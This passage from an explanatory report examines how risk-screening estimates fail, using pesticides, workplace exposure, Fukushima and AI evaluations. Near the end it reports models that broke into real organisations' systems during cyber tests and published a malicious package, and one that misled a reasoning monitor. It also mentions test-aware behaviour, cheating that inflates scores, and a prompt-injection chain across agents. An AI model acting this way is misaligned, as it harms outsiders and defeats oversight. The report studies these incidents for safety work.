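Knäbel, Stehle and colleagues, in *Regulatory FOCUS Surface Water Models Fail to Predict Insecticide Concentrations* (2012), tested this claim with 122 insecticide concentrations from 22 field studies in Europe, the United States, South Africa and Argentina. They ran every FOCUS step for the crops and conditions at each site, and generally compared the highest prediction with the measured concentration.

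| FOCUS step | Measurements above the prediction, in water | Measurements above the prediction, in sediment |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 13% |
| Step 3 | 23% | 42% |
| Step 4 | 31% | 49% |
| Step 3 with real site data | 43% | 78% |

Step 1's pessimistic predictions were typically about 100 times too high, yet about three of the 77 water samples still exceeded them. Step 3 missed its 10% target by a wide margin.

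For the last row, Knäbel and colleagues replaced the standard assumptions with the weather, spraying, field and stream conditions reported in the field studies. The predictions were then too low more often, and they still bore no relation to the measurements. Realistic inputs should have brought a sound model's predictions closer to the measurements, so the pessimistic inputs had apparently been compensating for errors in the model itself. For example, the model caps runoff from a field at 2 mm an hour, so it spreads 16 mm of runoff over eight hours. In a real storm most of that water could reach the stream much sooner, which may produce a higher peak.

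Farmers spraying too close to the water can't explain why step 3 fell short, because step 3 does not assume that they keep their distance. Such spraying could explain at most the extra 8 percentage points at step 4. The inclusion of sites outside Europe doesn't explain the result either, since step 3 did worse in the European Union, where 8 of 24 water samples exceeded its predictions. The study could not rule out that farmers used more pesticide than the rules allow.

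A more serious weakness is that the 22 field studies were not a random sample of streams, because scientists tend to look for insecticides where they expect to find them. Knäbel and colleagues point out that many of the samples probably missed the peak, and that among samples timed to follow an event such as heavy rain, 37% exceeded the step 3 prediction. That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't remove the bias in the choice of places. The study shows that concentrations can exceed the step 3 prediction, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how often they do so in ordinary European streams.

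A newer test used monitoring data from 124 stretches of German streams, sampled in 2018 and 2019 whenever the water rose by at least 5 cm. *Confronting pesticide exposure predictions from different models to observations* (Scharlach, Boström and colleagues, 2026) compared the average prediction for each of 36 pesticides with the 90th percentile and the maximum of its measured concentrations.

| FOCUS step | Pesticides whose 90th percentile exceeded the prediction | Pesticides whose highest measurement exceeded it |
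|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Step 2 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

These results are much better, partly because FOCUS was designed with streams like these in mind. The method also differs, since using the 90th percentile excludes the highest tenth of the measurements from the comparison. That is a fair test of a model meant to cover 90% of cases, but a model could pass it and still be useless as a bound. Both studies nevertheless found that shortfalls became more common as the models became more refined.

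Scharlach and colleagues also show that one reasonable correction can remove most of a safety margin. They tried a simpler model, a single equation in which the prediction is proportional to the share of the surrounding land that farmers spray. The standard assumption is 20%, but land-use maps put the average at 4.4%. Using the lower figure cut every prediction by a factor of 4.5. The typical overestimate shrank from about 30 times to about 6 times, but the number of pesticides whose highest measurement exceeded the prediction rose from 13 to 32 out of 59. The 20% figure was wrong for nearly every crop, but it had compensated for other factors that the equation leaves out.

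One remedy is to add a margin based on the observed errors. Knäbel and colleagues suggest that regulators either rely on step 1 or multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 by about ten. In their data, the multiplication would have cut the share of water samples above the step 3 prediction from 23% to 4%, and above the step 4 prediction from 31% to 6.5%. In both studies, pesticides may have exceeded a prediction without doing harm, because regulators compare predictions with toxicity limits that have their own safety margins.

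### Solvents and dust at work

Companies that sell chemicals in the EU must show that workers can handle them safely. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, they may start with a simple tool that is supposed to overestimate how much of a substance workers breathe in. The most popular tool is the Targeted Risk Assessment (TRA) from ECETOC, a research centre for the chemical industry. A user chooses a category of work, such as applying glue with a roller, and enters details like how easily the substance evaporates and how well ventilated the workplace is.

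Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health sponsored the largest test of such tools, the ETEAM project. Van Tongeren, Lamb and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Lower Tier Exposure Tools Used for REACH*, compared the tools' estimates with nearly 4,000 workplace measurements from Europe and the United States. They found the tools generally conservative, but not always conservative enough to cover the 75th or 90th percentile of exposure that the REACH guidance requires. The tools were more conservative for powders than for liquids that evaporate easily.

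With one exception, the tools were also less conservative in situations where they gave a low estimate. This matters a great deal for screening, because items with low estimates are the ones that skip deep evaluation. Any imperfect tool is likely to show some of this effect. If an assessor sorts 1,000 estimates by size, the lowest 100 will include a disproportionate number that came out low by mistake. A tool's average record can therefore make the screened-out items look safer than they are.

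Smaller tests suggest that the failures cluster in certain kinds of work. Schlueter and Tischer (2020), in *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments*, review a Japanese study of the solvent ethylbenzene. Measurements exceeded the TRA estimate in only 3 of 52 manufacturing tasks but in 27 of 85 painting tasks, and all 27 of the painting failures came from painting sections of ships' hulls. In a Dutch study of workers laying plastic floors, 12 of 14 samples exceeded the estimate, and 10 still did after the researchers entered more realistic figures for ventilation and temperature. In a simulated spray-painting job, the TRA estimate was 3.6 times too high. If failures cluster like this, regulators could exclude the problem tasks from screening, as EFSA does with the most potent groups of carcinogens, but they would have to measure enough kinds of work to find those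 tasks.

ECETOC objected that many of the ETEAM data sets contained few samples, that a few data sets strongly influenced the results, and that the project had assigned some jobs to the wrong category. It called the findings on underestimation premature and said the underestimation was less severe than reported. These are reasonable complaints about old data that others had gathered for other purposes.

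*Evaluation of Exposure Assessment Tools under REACH* (Lee, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) avoided several of these problems by using new measurements. Industrial hygienists took 293 air samples at 18 American workplaces and recorded the details that the tools require. Six assessors then chose the inputs without seeing the measurements, and met to settle their differences. There was enough data to judge only liquids that evaporate easily. For these, measurements exceeded the estimate more often with version 3 of the TRA than with version 2, in every category of work and every setting compared. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because version 3 refines some of the inputs.

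More refined tools aren't always less cautious, however. Researchers at Lund University visited workplaces and compared typical measured exposures with high estimates from three tools. Measurements exceeded the TRA estimate in 31% of cases, but exceeded the estimate from the Advanced REACH Tool, the most detailed of the three, in only 3%. The Advanced REACH Tool estimates a range of exposures, so its user can choose a high value from that range. The refinements to FOCUS, by contrast, lowered the prediction by making the conditions more realistic. A detailed model can support a cautious estimate if the assessor still chooses a cautious value from its output.

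Whether an estimate is conservative also depends on who uses the tool. When ETEAM gave users identical descriptions of a job, their estimates generally differed by several orders of magnitude, even with the same tool. Most of the difference came from vaguely defined choices, such as the category of work and how dusty a powder is, and fuller descriptions did not make users agree more. Schlueter and Tischer conclude that this spread is likely to outweigh any overestimation built into the tools. Lee and colleagues required their group to agree on every input, so their results probably show the tools at their best. In an ordinary company, one employee chooses the inputs alone and may know which choices would let the product pass.

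### Generic thresholds against other estimates

Researchers have checked the thresholds that toxicologists apply to untested chemicals by comparing them with other estimates of a safe or active dose, because sampling a stream cannot show whether a threshold is safe.

*Estimating provisional margins of exposure for data-poor chemicals using high-throughput computational methods* (2022), by researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency and elsewhere, took three doses for each chemical and divided each by the same estimate of how much of it people take in. The result is called a *margin of exposure*, and a lower margin makes a chemical look more dangerous. The first dose was the generic threshold for the chemical's class. The second was the daily dose that would bring a person's blood to the concentration at which the chemical affects cells or proteins in automated laboratory tests.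 The third was a low no-effect dose from animal studies.

The generic threshold gave a lower margin than the laboratory tests for 590 of 709 chemicals (83%), and a lower margin than the animal data for 520 of 522.

Much of the second result's near-perfect score is built into the method, because the thresholds include a safety factor of 100 and the animal doses do not. A threshold could fail this comparison only if an animal dose was less than a hundredth of the 5th percentile for its class. If the researchers had also divided the animal doses by 100, perhaps 5% of the chemicals would have fallen below their thresholds, as the method allows. The two failures are therefore more worrying than they look, because the supposedly safe intake for those chemicals was at least as high as the no-effect dose in animals. They might be among the 130 chemicals that the usual decision tree would have sent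 for individual study but that the researchers kept in for the comparison.

The 83% is harder to interpret. For the other 119 chemicals, the threshold was no more cautious than the laboratory dose, but a reaction in a dish of cells does not always mean harm to a person. Cell tests can also miss damage that occurs only in a whole body, such as an effect on a developing child. Because the comparison is between two indirect estimates, it can show that they disagree but not which is right. It also can't show whether the intake figures are high enough, since every margin uses the same intake.

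It is fairer to compare the thresholds with reference doses, which also include safety factors. A reference dose is the daily intake that an agency considers safe after reviewing a chemical's own data. *In Silico Prediction of Chronic Oral Reference Doses for PIANO Target Analytes* reports that Pham and colleagues found published reference doses to be, on average, about six times higher than the thresholds for the same chemicals. This suggests that the thresholds are usually cautious. But the average doesn't show how many chemicals had a reference dose below the threshold, meaning the threshold was not cautious enough.

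### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 13 m high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had estimated that a tsunami there would reach at most 6.1 m. The main buildings stood on ground 10 to 13 m above the sea. The water disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

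TEPCO's estimates of tsunami height had risen over the years. The original application in the 1960s used 3.122 m, measured near Fukushima after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. A study after 2002 gave 5.7 m, and new data on the seabed and tides raised this to 6.1 m in 2009. After the accident, the company still called its earlier analysis conservative.

In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), who study tsunamis, identify several errors behind these figures:

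- *The earthquake was too small.* A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and gave each a maximum based on a past earthquake. TEPCO assumed a magnitude of about 7.5, while the earthquake in 2011 was about 9. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that the best practice was to assume that the largest known earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast, which would have meant at least 8.2.
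- *The calculation stopped at the shoreline.* TEPCO apparently treated the height of the water there as the height of the flood, as if the sea would rise like water in a bath. But a long wave that hits a vertical wall can climb to more than twice its original height.
- *The distant sources were too few.* In 2010 TEPCO considered a large earthquake off Chile, but earthquakes elsewhere around the Pacific could send waves up to three times higher than the one that came from Chile that year.
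- *The evidence came from a different landscape.* TEPCO looked for sand left by old tsunamis and reported none. The site had once been a cliff about 30 m high, which the company had cut down to 10 m to build the plant. A tsunami could have missed the top of the cliff and still flooded the plant.

TEPCO also had higher estimates. In 2008 it calculated waves of 8.4 to 10.2 m using a government body's view of where large earthquakes could occur, and 8.7 to 9.2 m using research on a tsunami in the year 869. It set aside the first estimate because there was "no wave source model" and the second because it wanted to look for deposits first.

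The figure of 10.2 m was well below the real wave, but it was above the ground level of the lowest reactors, so a screen that used it would have sent the flood risk for closer study. A first-pass estimate can be too low and still lead to the right decision if it exceeds the limit. A modest safety factor on the accepted figure would not have prompted closer study. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that standards call for a factor of 1.5 on earthquake shaking and ask why nobody applied one at least as large to flooding. Multiplying 6.1 m by 1.5 gives about 9.2 m, which is still below the level of the buildings. The 6.1 m estimate failed because it described the wrong earthquake, and a margin meant for ordinary uncertainty was too small to correct that.

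Three other plants along the coast faced the same tsunami.

| Plant | Estimate before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 | Ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10 to 13 m |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m |

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was the closest to the earthquake and survived with little damage. Its planners started with no better calculation. In 1968 a committee of engineers concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the likely maximum was about 3 m. The committee also knew of larger tsunamis in 869 and 1611, and although it did not know how high they had been at the site, it set the ground level at 14.8 m. Later studies raised the estimate to 9.1 m in 1987 and 13.6 m in 2002.

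The plant would have flooded if the company had built to its 1968 calculation, or even its 1987 one. It was protected because the company left room for events that nobody could yet quantify. It also had some luck, because the earthquake lowered the site by a metre and left less than a metre to spare.

People study Fukushima because its estimate failed, so the case shows how such an estimate can go wrong but not how often. The four plants are a slightly better sample. The estimate was higher than the tsunami at two of them and about half the tsunami's height at the other two. But all four faced the same earthquake, so they are hardly four independent tests.

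### How far an AI model's score can move

AI evaluators can check a light test by giving the same model better prompts, tools or training, or more computing time, and seeing how far its score rises. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called *elicitation*. The difference between the first score and the best one anyone can obtain corresponds to the difference between a predicted and a measured concentration.

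More attempts alone can make this gap very large. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 200 | 98% |

An evaluator who allows one attempt would conclude that the model nearly always fails. An attacker who can make 200 attempts would nearly always succeed, as long as they can easily tell when one has worked. HonestCyberEval allows 15 attempts, so a model that fails all of them might still succeed with more. Attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and there are some tasks it cannot do however often it tries. The table therefore exaggerates the gain from extra attempts for many tasks, but an evaluator can't know by how much without running more.

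How evaluators count results can matter as much as the help they give. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed about 24-fold depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat. An evaluator who multiplied the usual figure of 11.3 hours by ten for safety would get 113 hours, less than half of the highest result. That result counts cheating as success, so it probably overstates the model's skill. But a pessimistic first pass is supposed to cover the figures that might be right, and a tenfold margin would not cover this one.

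Models may also behave differently when they can tell that somebody is testing them, which could lower a score without lowering the risk.

It is hard to say whether the margins developers have used would cover such gaps, because the units differ. Anthropic's sixfold buffer and its later fourfold trigger are multiples of effective compute, while the gaps are measured in hours of work or the share of tasks solved. To compare them, an evaluator would have to know how much a fourfold increase in effective compute raises the score on a particular test.

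Evaluators could instead set a margin from the errors they observe, as Knäbel and colleagues did. They would run the light test on a number of models, then have another team get the best performance it can from each. Suppose they did this for 19 models and the largest improvement was eightfold. If the next model is like the others, multiplying its light-test score by eight would have only a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating what the second team could get from it, because each of the 20 models is equally likely to have the largest improvement. However, the newest models most need screening and are the least like those already tested. The second team might also get less from a model than attackers will, which would make the margin too small from the start.

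### How estimates lose their pessimism

One common cause of these failures is that the assessor used an ordinary value where an extreme one was needed. Examples are the FOCUS limit on how fast water runs off a field and the average speed of incoming objects in the Westinghouse meteorite estimate. Such values are easy to overlook when the other assumptions are pessimistic. Suppose the retailer's assessor doubles the refund agent's usual traffic to 4,000 conversations a day and assumes that every one ends in a wrongful refund, but uses an average refund of £10 instead of the £50 limit. The estimate is then £40,000 a day. Two of the three inputs look very cautious, yet the retailer could lose £100,000 on a day with ordinary traffic.

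Assessors also mistake the worst event on record for the worst that can happen. Fukushima's zones are one example, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu describe another. After a tsunami in 1983, people on the Japanese island of Okushiri built a 4.5 m sea wall, and in 1993 an 11 m flood went over it.

If conditions stay the same, every year is equally likely to have the worst event, so with n years of records and m years still to come, the chance of an event worse than any on record is m ÷ (n + m). For a plant that will run for 40 years on a coast with 100 years of records, that is 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%. The retailer's logs cover only a year, so even if customers never learn any new tricks, there is an even chance that the coming year will include a month worse than any in the logs. Wrongful refunds therefore have about an even chance of exceeding the colleague's proposed maximum of 2% within a year.

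The most important cause for screening is the habit of refining an estimate until it passes. Drouin and colleagues describe this as general practice in nuclear screening, and it leaves many items just below the limit with little room for error. European pesticide assessments show the same pattern. Of the 29 approved insecticides that Knäbel and colleagues looked up, only five passed on the early steps, while four relied on step 3 and 20 on step 4, which had the worst record of the standard steps. A regulator could truthfully say that the system begins with an extreme worst case, but few of these approvals depended on it.

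Refining an estimate repeatedly can make an assessor more likely to drop a real risk, even if each new estimate is as good as the last. Suppose a risk is above the criterion, and any one estimate has a 20% chance of wrongly putting it below. An assessor who makes a single estimate will drop the risk 20% of the time. An assessor who makes up to five, and stops at the first that falls below the criterion, will drop it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the errors are independent. They rarely are, since later estimates reuse much of the same data, so the true figure would be lower. But the bias is always toward dropping the risk, because assessors look for mistakes in an estimate that fails the criterion and seldom do so once one passes. At Fukushima, TEPCO asked for more evidence before it would accept tsunami estimates of 8 to 10 m, but accepted 5.7 m without it.

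An organisation can limit this bias by deciding in advance which assumptions an assessor may relax and what evidence each change requires. The retailer could rule that nobody may assume a wrongful-refund rate below 100% until testers have spent a week trying to trick the agent. The colleague with the logs would have to wait for the testers' results, even if £2,000 a day were a convenient figure.

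## What a screen can miss even when every estimate is high

Even if an assessor avoids all these errors and every estimate is at least as high as the true risk, the screen can still miss something serious. Each estimate covers one listed risk, on its own, under the conditions the assessor assumed, and harm can come from outside those limits.

### Cases outside the range studied

An entry can look complete and still leave out the worst case. In the pipe-break example from Drouin and colleagues, an analyst who studies only breaks from 8 to 24 inches wide finds a true upper limit for that range but not for a 4-inch break.

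A smaller break can be at least as serious as a large one. A large break empties the reactor quickly, but it also lowers the pressure enough for low-pressure pumps to refill it. After a small break, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps, and the plant then depends on other equipment.

Leaving out some break sizes also makes accidents look rarer than they are. Suppose large breaks happen once in 100,000 years, smaller ones happen once in 2,000 years, and either kind damages the core at most one time in 100. An analyst who counts only the large breaks gets a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. Counting every break gives about 5 in a million, roughly fifty times higher. To avoid such gaps, Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to study the possible accidents until a worse credible outcome seems unlikely. Analysts have to use judgement to decide when they have reached that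 point, because no calculation can show that a list is complete.

A plant's operating state can create a similar gap. Drouin and colleagues do not let analysts assume that a hazard they dropped for a reactor at full power is also negligible during a shutdown, when crews may have taken backup equipment apart for repair. Similarly, if the retailer's payment software fails one afternoon, staff might let the refund agent record refunds in a spreadsheet and pay them later, and the daily cap would not apply to any of them.

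### Small risks that add up

Suppose analysts at an older US plant dropped 100 external hazards that each contributed 0.99 in a million per year to core damage frequency, just under the criterion. The total would be 99 in a million, almost the entire limit for the plant, without counting the risks that stayed in the model. A list of that length is realistic, since the Belgian engineers started with 97 hazards. Their total was probably far lower because many of those hazards were far below the criterion. But an analyst who checks hazards one at a time would approve both lists.

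To address this, the nuclear rule from Drouin and colleagues requires each dropped sequence to be below 1% of a hazard's core damage frequency and the sum of all dropped sequences to be below 5%. Suppose fires at a plant contribute 10 in a million per year to core damage frequency. Each dropped sequence must then be below 0.1 in a million per year, and their sum below 0.5 in a million. If every candidate contributes 0.09 in a million, the analyst can drop at most five.

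The limit on the sum also makes it harder to hide a large risk by dividing it. Suppose one fire sequence contributes 0.6 in a million, which is 6% of the total and too much to drop. An analyst could split it into ten sequences, one for each cabinet where the fire might start. Each would contribute 0.06 in a million and pass the first test, but the ten would still add up to 0.6 in a million and fail the second. The analyst would then have to lower the limit for single sequences until the sum passed. An analyst could still split a sequence of 0.4 in a million into five and drop them all, if other dropped sequences didn't push the sum over its limit, but could never drop 5% or more of the total.

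A percentage limit requires an estimate of the total risk, which nuclear analysts get from their model of the plant. An organisation without such a model can set a fixed allowance and compare it with the sum of the pessimistic estimates for every risk it has dropped. Because each estimate is an upper bound, the sum is an upper bound on their combined risk. If the retailer will accept up to £20,000 a day in unstudied losses, it can drop four risks with bounds of £5,000 each. Before dropping a fifth, it must find a tighter bound for one of the five or study one properly.

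Keeping a running total of the estimates takes little extra work, but one person has to do it. If five departments each screen their own agents, each may stay within £20,000 while the company's total reaches £100,000. Harms measured in different units, such as lost money and leaked addresses, need separate totals.

### Harmless doses with a joint effect

Adding up harms works if each dropped risk does its damage separately. Some risks do much more damage together.

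In a test on yeast cells, Silva and colleagues (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. They kept each chemical well below the concentration at which it had an observable effect alone, and set the proportions by potency so that no single chemical could dominate. The mixture still had a substantial effect.

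Silva and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the combined effect. Under *independent action*, each chemical has its own separate chance of causing the effect. Eight chemicals that each cause 1% of the maximum effect would together cause about 7.7% of it (1 − 0.99⁸). Adding the eight effects gives 8%. Both methods clearly underestimated the measured effect. *Concentration addition* predicted it well. It adds the doses, adjusted for potency, and then calculates the effect as if all eight were the same substance.

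The order matters because many response curves start almost flat and then steepen. Suppose the effect is d² ÷ (1 + d²), where d is the dose as a fraction of the dose that produces half the maximum effect. One chemical at d = 0.1 produces 1% of the maximum, which a researcher could easily miss. Eight such chemicals together amount to d = 0.8 and produce 39%.

Live animals can respond similarly. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish* reports that a mixture of oestrogenic chemicals produced an effect of more than 50% at concentrations where each chemical alone had no effect.

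Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025), in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, cite evidence that mixtures of phthalates and pesticides with different mechanisms caused severe malformations in animals at doses well below each chemical's no-effect dose. This is evidence against the sceptics' argument that chemicals with different mechanisms act independently, so that a mixture is harmless if each chemical in it is.

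Sceptics also point to the safety factors already in the limits. If a limit is 100 times below the no-effect dose in animals, about 100 chemicals would have to be at their limits, with their doses adding up, to equal one chemical at its no-effect dose. Backhaus and colleagues answer that these factors barely cover the uncertainty about single chemicals. This is a good answer for unusually sensitive people, because the factor of 100 is meant to protect them and leaves them little extra margin. Backhaus and colleagues also cite an assessment of chemicals linked to declining sperm quality, in which combined exposure was 5 to 100 times the acceptable total. Scholze and Kortenkamp worked on both that assessment and the paper with Backhaus.

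### The hazard index and the mixture factor

Assessors can screen a known mixture with a *hazard index*:

hazard index = (exposure to chemical 1 ÷ its safe level) + (exposure to chemical 2 ÷ its safe level) + …

Each ratio is a *risk quotient*. A chemical passes on its own if its quotient is at most 1, and the mixture passes if the quotients add up to at most 1. Five chemicals at 40% of their safe levels would each pass alone, but their quotients add up to 2, so the mixture needs closer study.

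Calculating the index requires knowing what is in the mixture. A company that registers a new chemical in the EU seldom knows what else people are exposed to, and regulators may lack the staff to find out. Backhaus and colleagues therefore want to add a *mixture allocation factor* to REACH. It would lower every chemical's highest acceptable quotient from 1 to 1 divided by the factor. The table shows the effect on an invented mixture of five chemicals.

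| Chemical | Quotient now | With a factor of 5 (limit 0.2) | With a factor of 2.5 (limit 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hazard index | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Only the makers of A and B would have to reduce exposure. If the doses simply add up, a factor equal to the number of chemicals always keeps the index at or below 1. A smaller factor is enough here because C, D and E contribute so little.

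Nobody knows the right factor for real mixtures, which may contain hundreds of chemicals. Regulators, companies and scientists are discussing values from 5 to 100, and Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting at 5 and reviewing it regularly. At 5, the index would exceed 1 if six chemicals reached their new limits. The factor is therefore a rough correction, but it would make REACH's screen of single chemicals more cautious without requiring a separate study of every mixture.

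The EU is unlikely to adopt the factor soon. Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and more than 250 academic scientists support it, but Cefic, the chemical industry's trade association, opposes it. Cefic's *Action 6 Avoid integrating MAF in REACH* (2025) argues that a blanket factor would force makers of products such as paints, fertilisers and adhesives to change their recipes or add safety measures.

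The European Commission drafted a revision of REACH in September 2025, but its internal scrutiny board rejected it. In April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission's environment department nevertheless publicised the scientists' case four months later, in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026). Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, notes that the Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes, but it is unclear whether it will use them to introduce the factor.

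### Combined hazards at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers face a version of this problem when two hazards occur together. EPRI describes its method as screening hazards individually and then checking the remaining ones for interactions. If analysts drop a hazard in the first step, they might never check how it interacts with others.

To close this gap at Japanese plants, *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that analysts keep any hazard that might matter in combination, even if it is negligible alone. Its example is a chemical release from a road accident near the site. An analyst might drop this as a single hazard, but the fumes could hamper operators or block access while staff are dealing with something else.

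Hazards can coincide because one triggers the other, as when an earthquake triggers a tsunami, or because they have a common cause. Unrelated hazards can also combine if the damage from the first lasts long enough. Suppose a severe storm and a severe flood each strike a plant once in 1,000 years on average, independently. The flood will follow within a day of the storm about 3 times in a billion years. If the plant needs six months to repair the storm damage, the flood will arrive during repairs about 5 times in 10 million years, about 180 times as often. An analyst who considers only simultaneous events would miss almost all of this risk.

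The main practical difficulty is the number of combinations. Choi and colleagues kept 25 hazards and sorted them into 16 groups, which reduced the number of pairs from 300 to 120. They then use a table to discard pairs that cannot occur together or clearly do not matter. For each pair left, analysts would first assume that the combination always damages the core, and drop it if it is rare enough even under that assumption. They would then study how the plant's equipment and staff would cope with the pairs they had not dropped. The table is still preliminary, and the later stages exist only in outline.

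### Agents that share tools

AI agents that pose little risk separately could cause serious harm together if they share tools or data, much as minor software flaws can when an attacker combines them. Suppose the retailer has a service agent that can look up any customer's address and write to a shared notes file, but cannot send anything outside the company. Its marketing agent can email anyone, but can read only the notes file. An assessor who estimates the most addresses each agent could leak by itself gets zero for both. Together they could leak every address if someone tricks the service agent into copying the addresses into the notes file and the marketing agent then emails the notes.

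A limit on the sum would not catch this, because zero plus zero is zero. Rating a group of agents by its riskiest member would not catch it either, because neither agent looks dangerous.

The assessor can treat all the agents that share a file, tool or memory as a single agent with all their permissions. This is quicker than checking every pair, since 30 agents make 435 pairs. Checking pairs might also miss leaks that need a chain of three agents. In this case, the combined agent can read addresses and send email, so it goes to deep evaluation.

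This bound is crude because if every agent uses the same database, the whole company's AI becomes a single entry, and the assessor can't drop any of it. The retailer would then have to separate some of the agents, for example by stopping the marketing agent from reading the notes. Once the software enforced this, an assessor could screen the two agents separately again.

### Verdicts that expire

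A correct screening decision can also be out of date a year later. EPRI calls the result of a screen a "snapshot in time". Its reasons for repeating a screen include new data and climate projections, a change in the industry standard for risk assessments, and orders from the regulator, such as those that followed Fukushima.

Changes in land use or nearby industry may also be a reason to revisit a screening decision. A new chemical depot beside the railway could invalidate a decision to ignore explosions, even if the plant itself hasn't changed.

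Drouin and colleagues add a check before any change to the plant. Analysts trace which equipment the change would affect and whether any earlier decision to drop a risk depended on that equipment. If none did, the old decisions stand. Otherwise, the analysts must screen the affected risks again or study them in detail. This takes less work than repeating the whole screen, but it works only if someone recorded the reason for each decision.

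AI capabilities change much faster than rivers or coastlines. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

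Suppose a company had decided in October 2025 that agents were too weak to do a certain harmful job unaided, even assuming a success rate of 25%, ten times what the index showed. Thirteen months later the best model was well past 25%, so the tenfold margin lasted no more than thirteen months. If the score had grown by the same percentage each month, it would have reached 25% in about eleven months, and a yearly review would have come slightly too late. The eleven-month figure is uncertain because two scores are not enough to tell whether growth was that smooth, and a percentage cannot keep multiplying as it nears 100.

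A calendar is also a poor trigger for repeating a screen because a company can switch models in a day. The results table in the same Anthropic announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By those figures, switching from either of them to Fable 5.2 would roughly double an agent's score. An organisation should therefore repeat any screen that relied on a model's weakness whenever it changes the model, or when a new model becomes available to the people it is worried about, such as fraudsters. A screen that relied on a spending cap needs repeating only when something affects the cap or the way agents can spend.

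### Assumptions that nobody checked

Some assumptions are wrong from the start. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and neither company knew.

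Anthropic began reviewing its test runs in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into an outside system, affecting three organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

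Such tests look harmless because everything in them is supposed to be invented. An assessor who believed they were isolated would have put the greatest possible harm to outsiders at zero, and multiplying that estimate by any safety factor would still have given zero. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Nuclear analysts walk around plants for the same reason.

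An assessor also could not have relied on the models to stop. When Anthropic later simulated the package incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

A second safeguard adds little if it depends on the same false belief. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the package incident because the model misled it by repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Suppose an assessor thinks the isolation fails once in 100 tests and the monitor misses one attack in 100. Multiplying the two gives one undetected attack in 10,000 tests. If the monitor always fails when the model believes it is isolated, the true figure could be close to one in 100.

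Anthropic's first search for incidents left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so it missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan looked for traces of a connection, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. It was a better first pass because it looked for evidence of a connection in a much wider set of records, whether or not anyone thought those tests had been online.

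The retailer can test its refund cap just as directly. It could set the cap to £50 for a few minutes, have the agent issue one full refund to a test account, and then ask for another. If the second payment goes through, the cap isn't being enforced, so losses could exceed £5,000.

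## How rare misses must be, and whether that can be shown

Any organisation that screens risks has to decide how many misses it can accept. The answer depends on how much work the screen saves and how much harm a miss does.

### What screening saves and what a miss costs

The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation lists 200 risks. A first pass takes 1 person-day per risk, and a deep evaluation takes 40 person-days. Assessors send 40 risks (one in five) to deep evaluation and drop the other 160.

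| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| First pass on 200 risks | 200 |
| Deep evaluation of 40 risks | 1,600 |
| Total with screening | 1,800 |
| Deep evaluation of all 200 risks, with no screening | 8,000 |
| Saving from screening | 6,200 |

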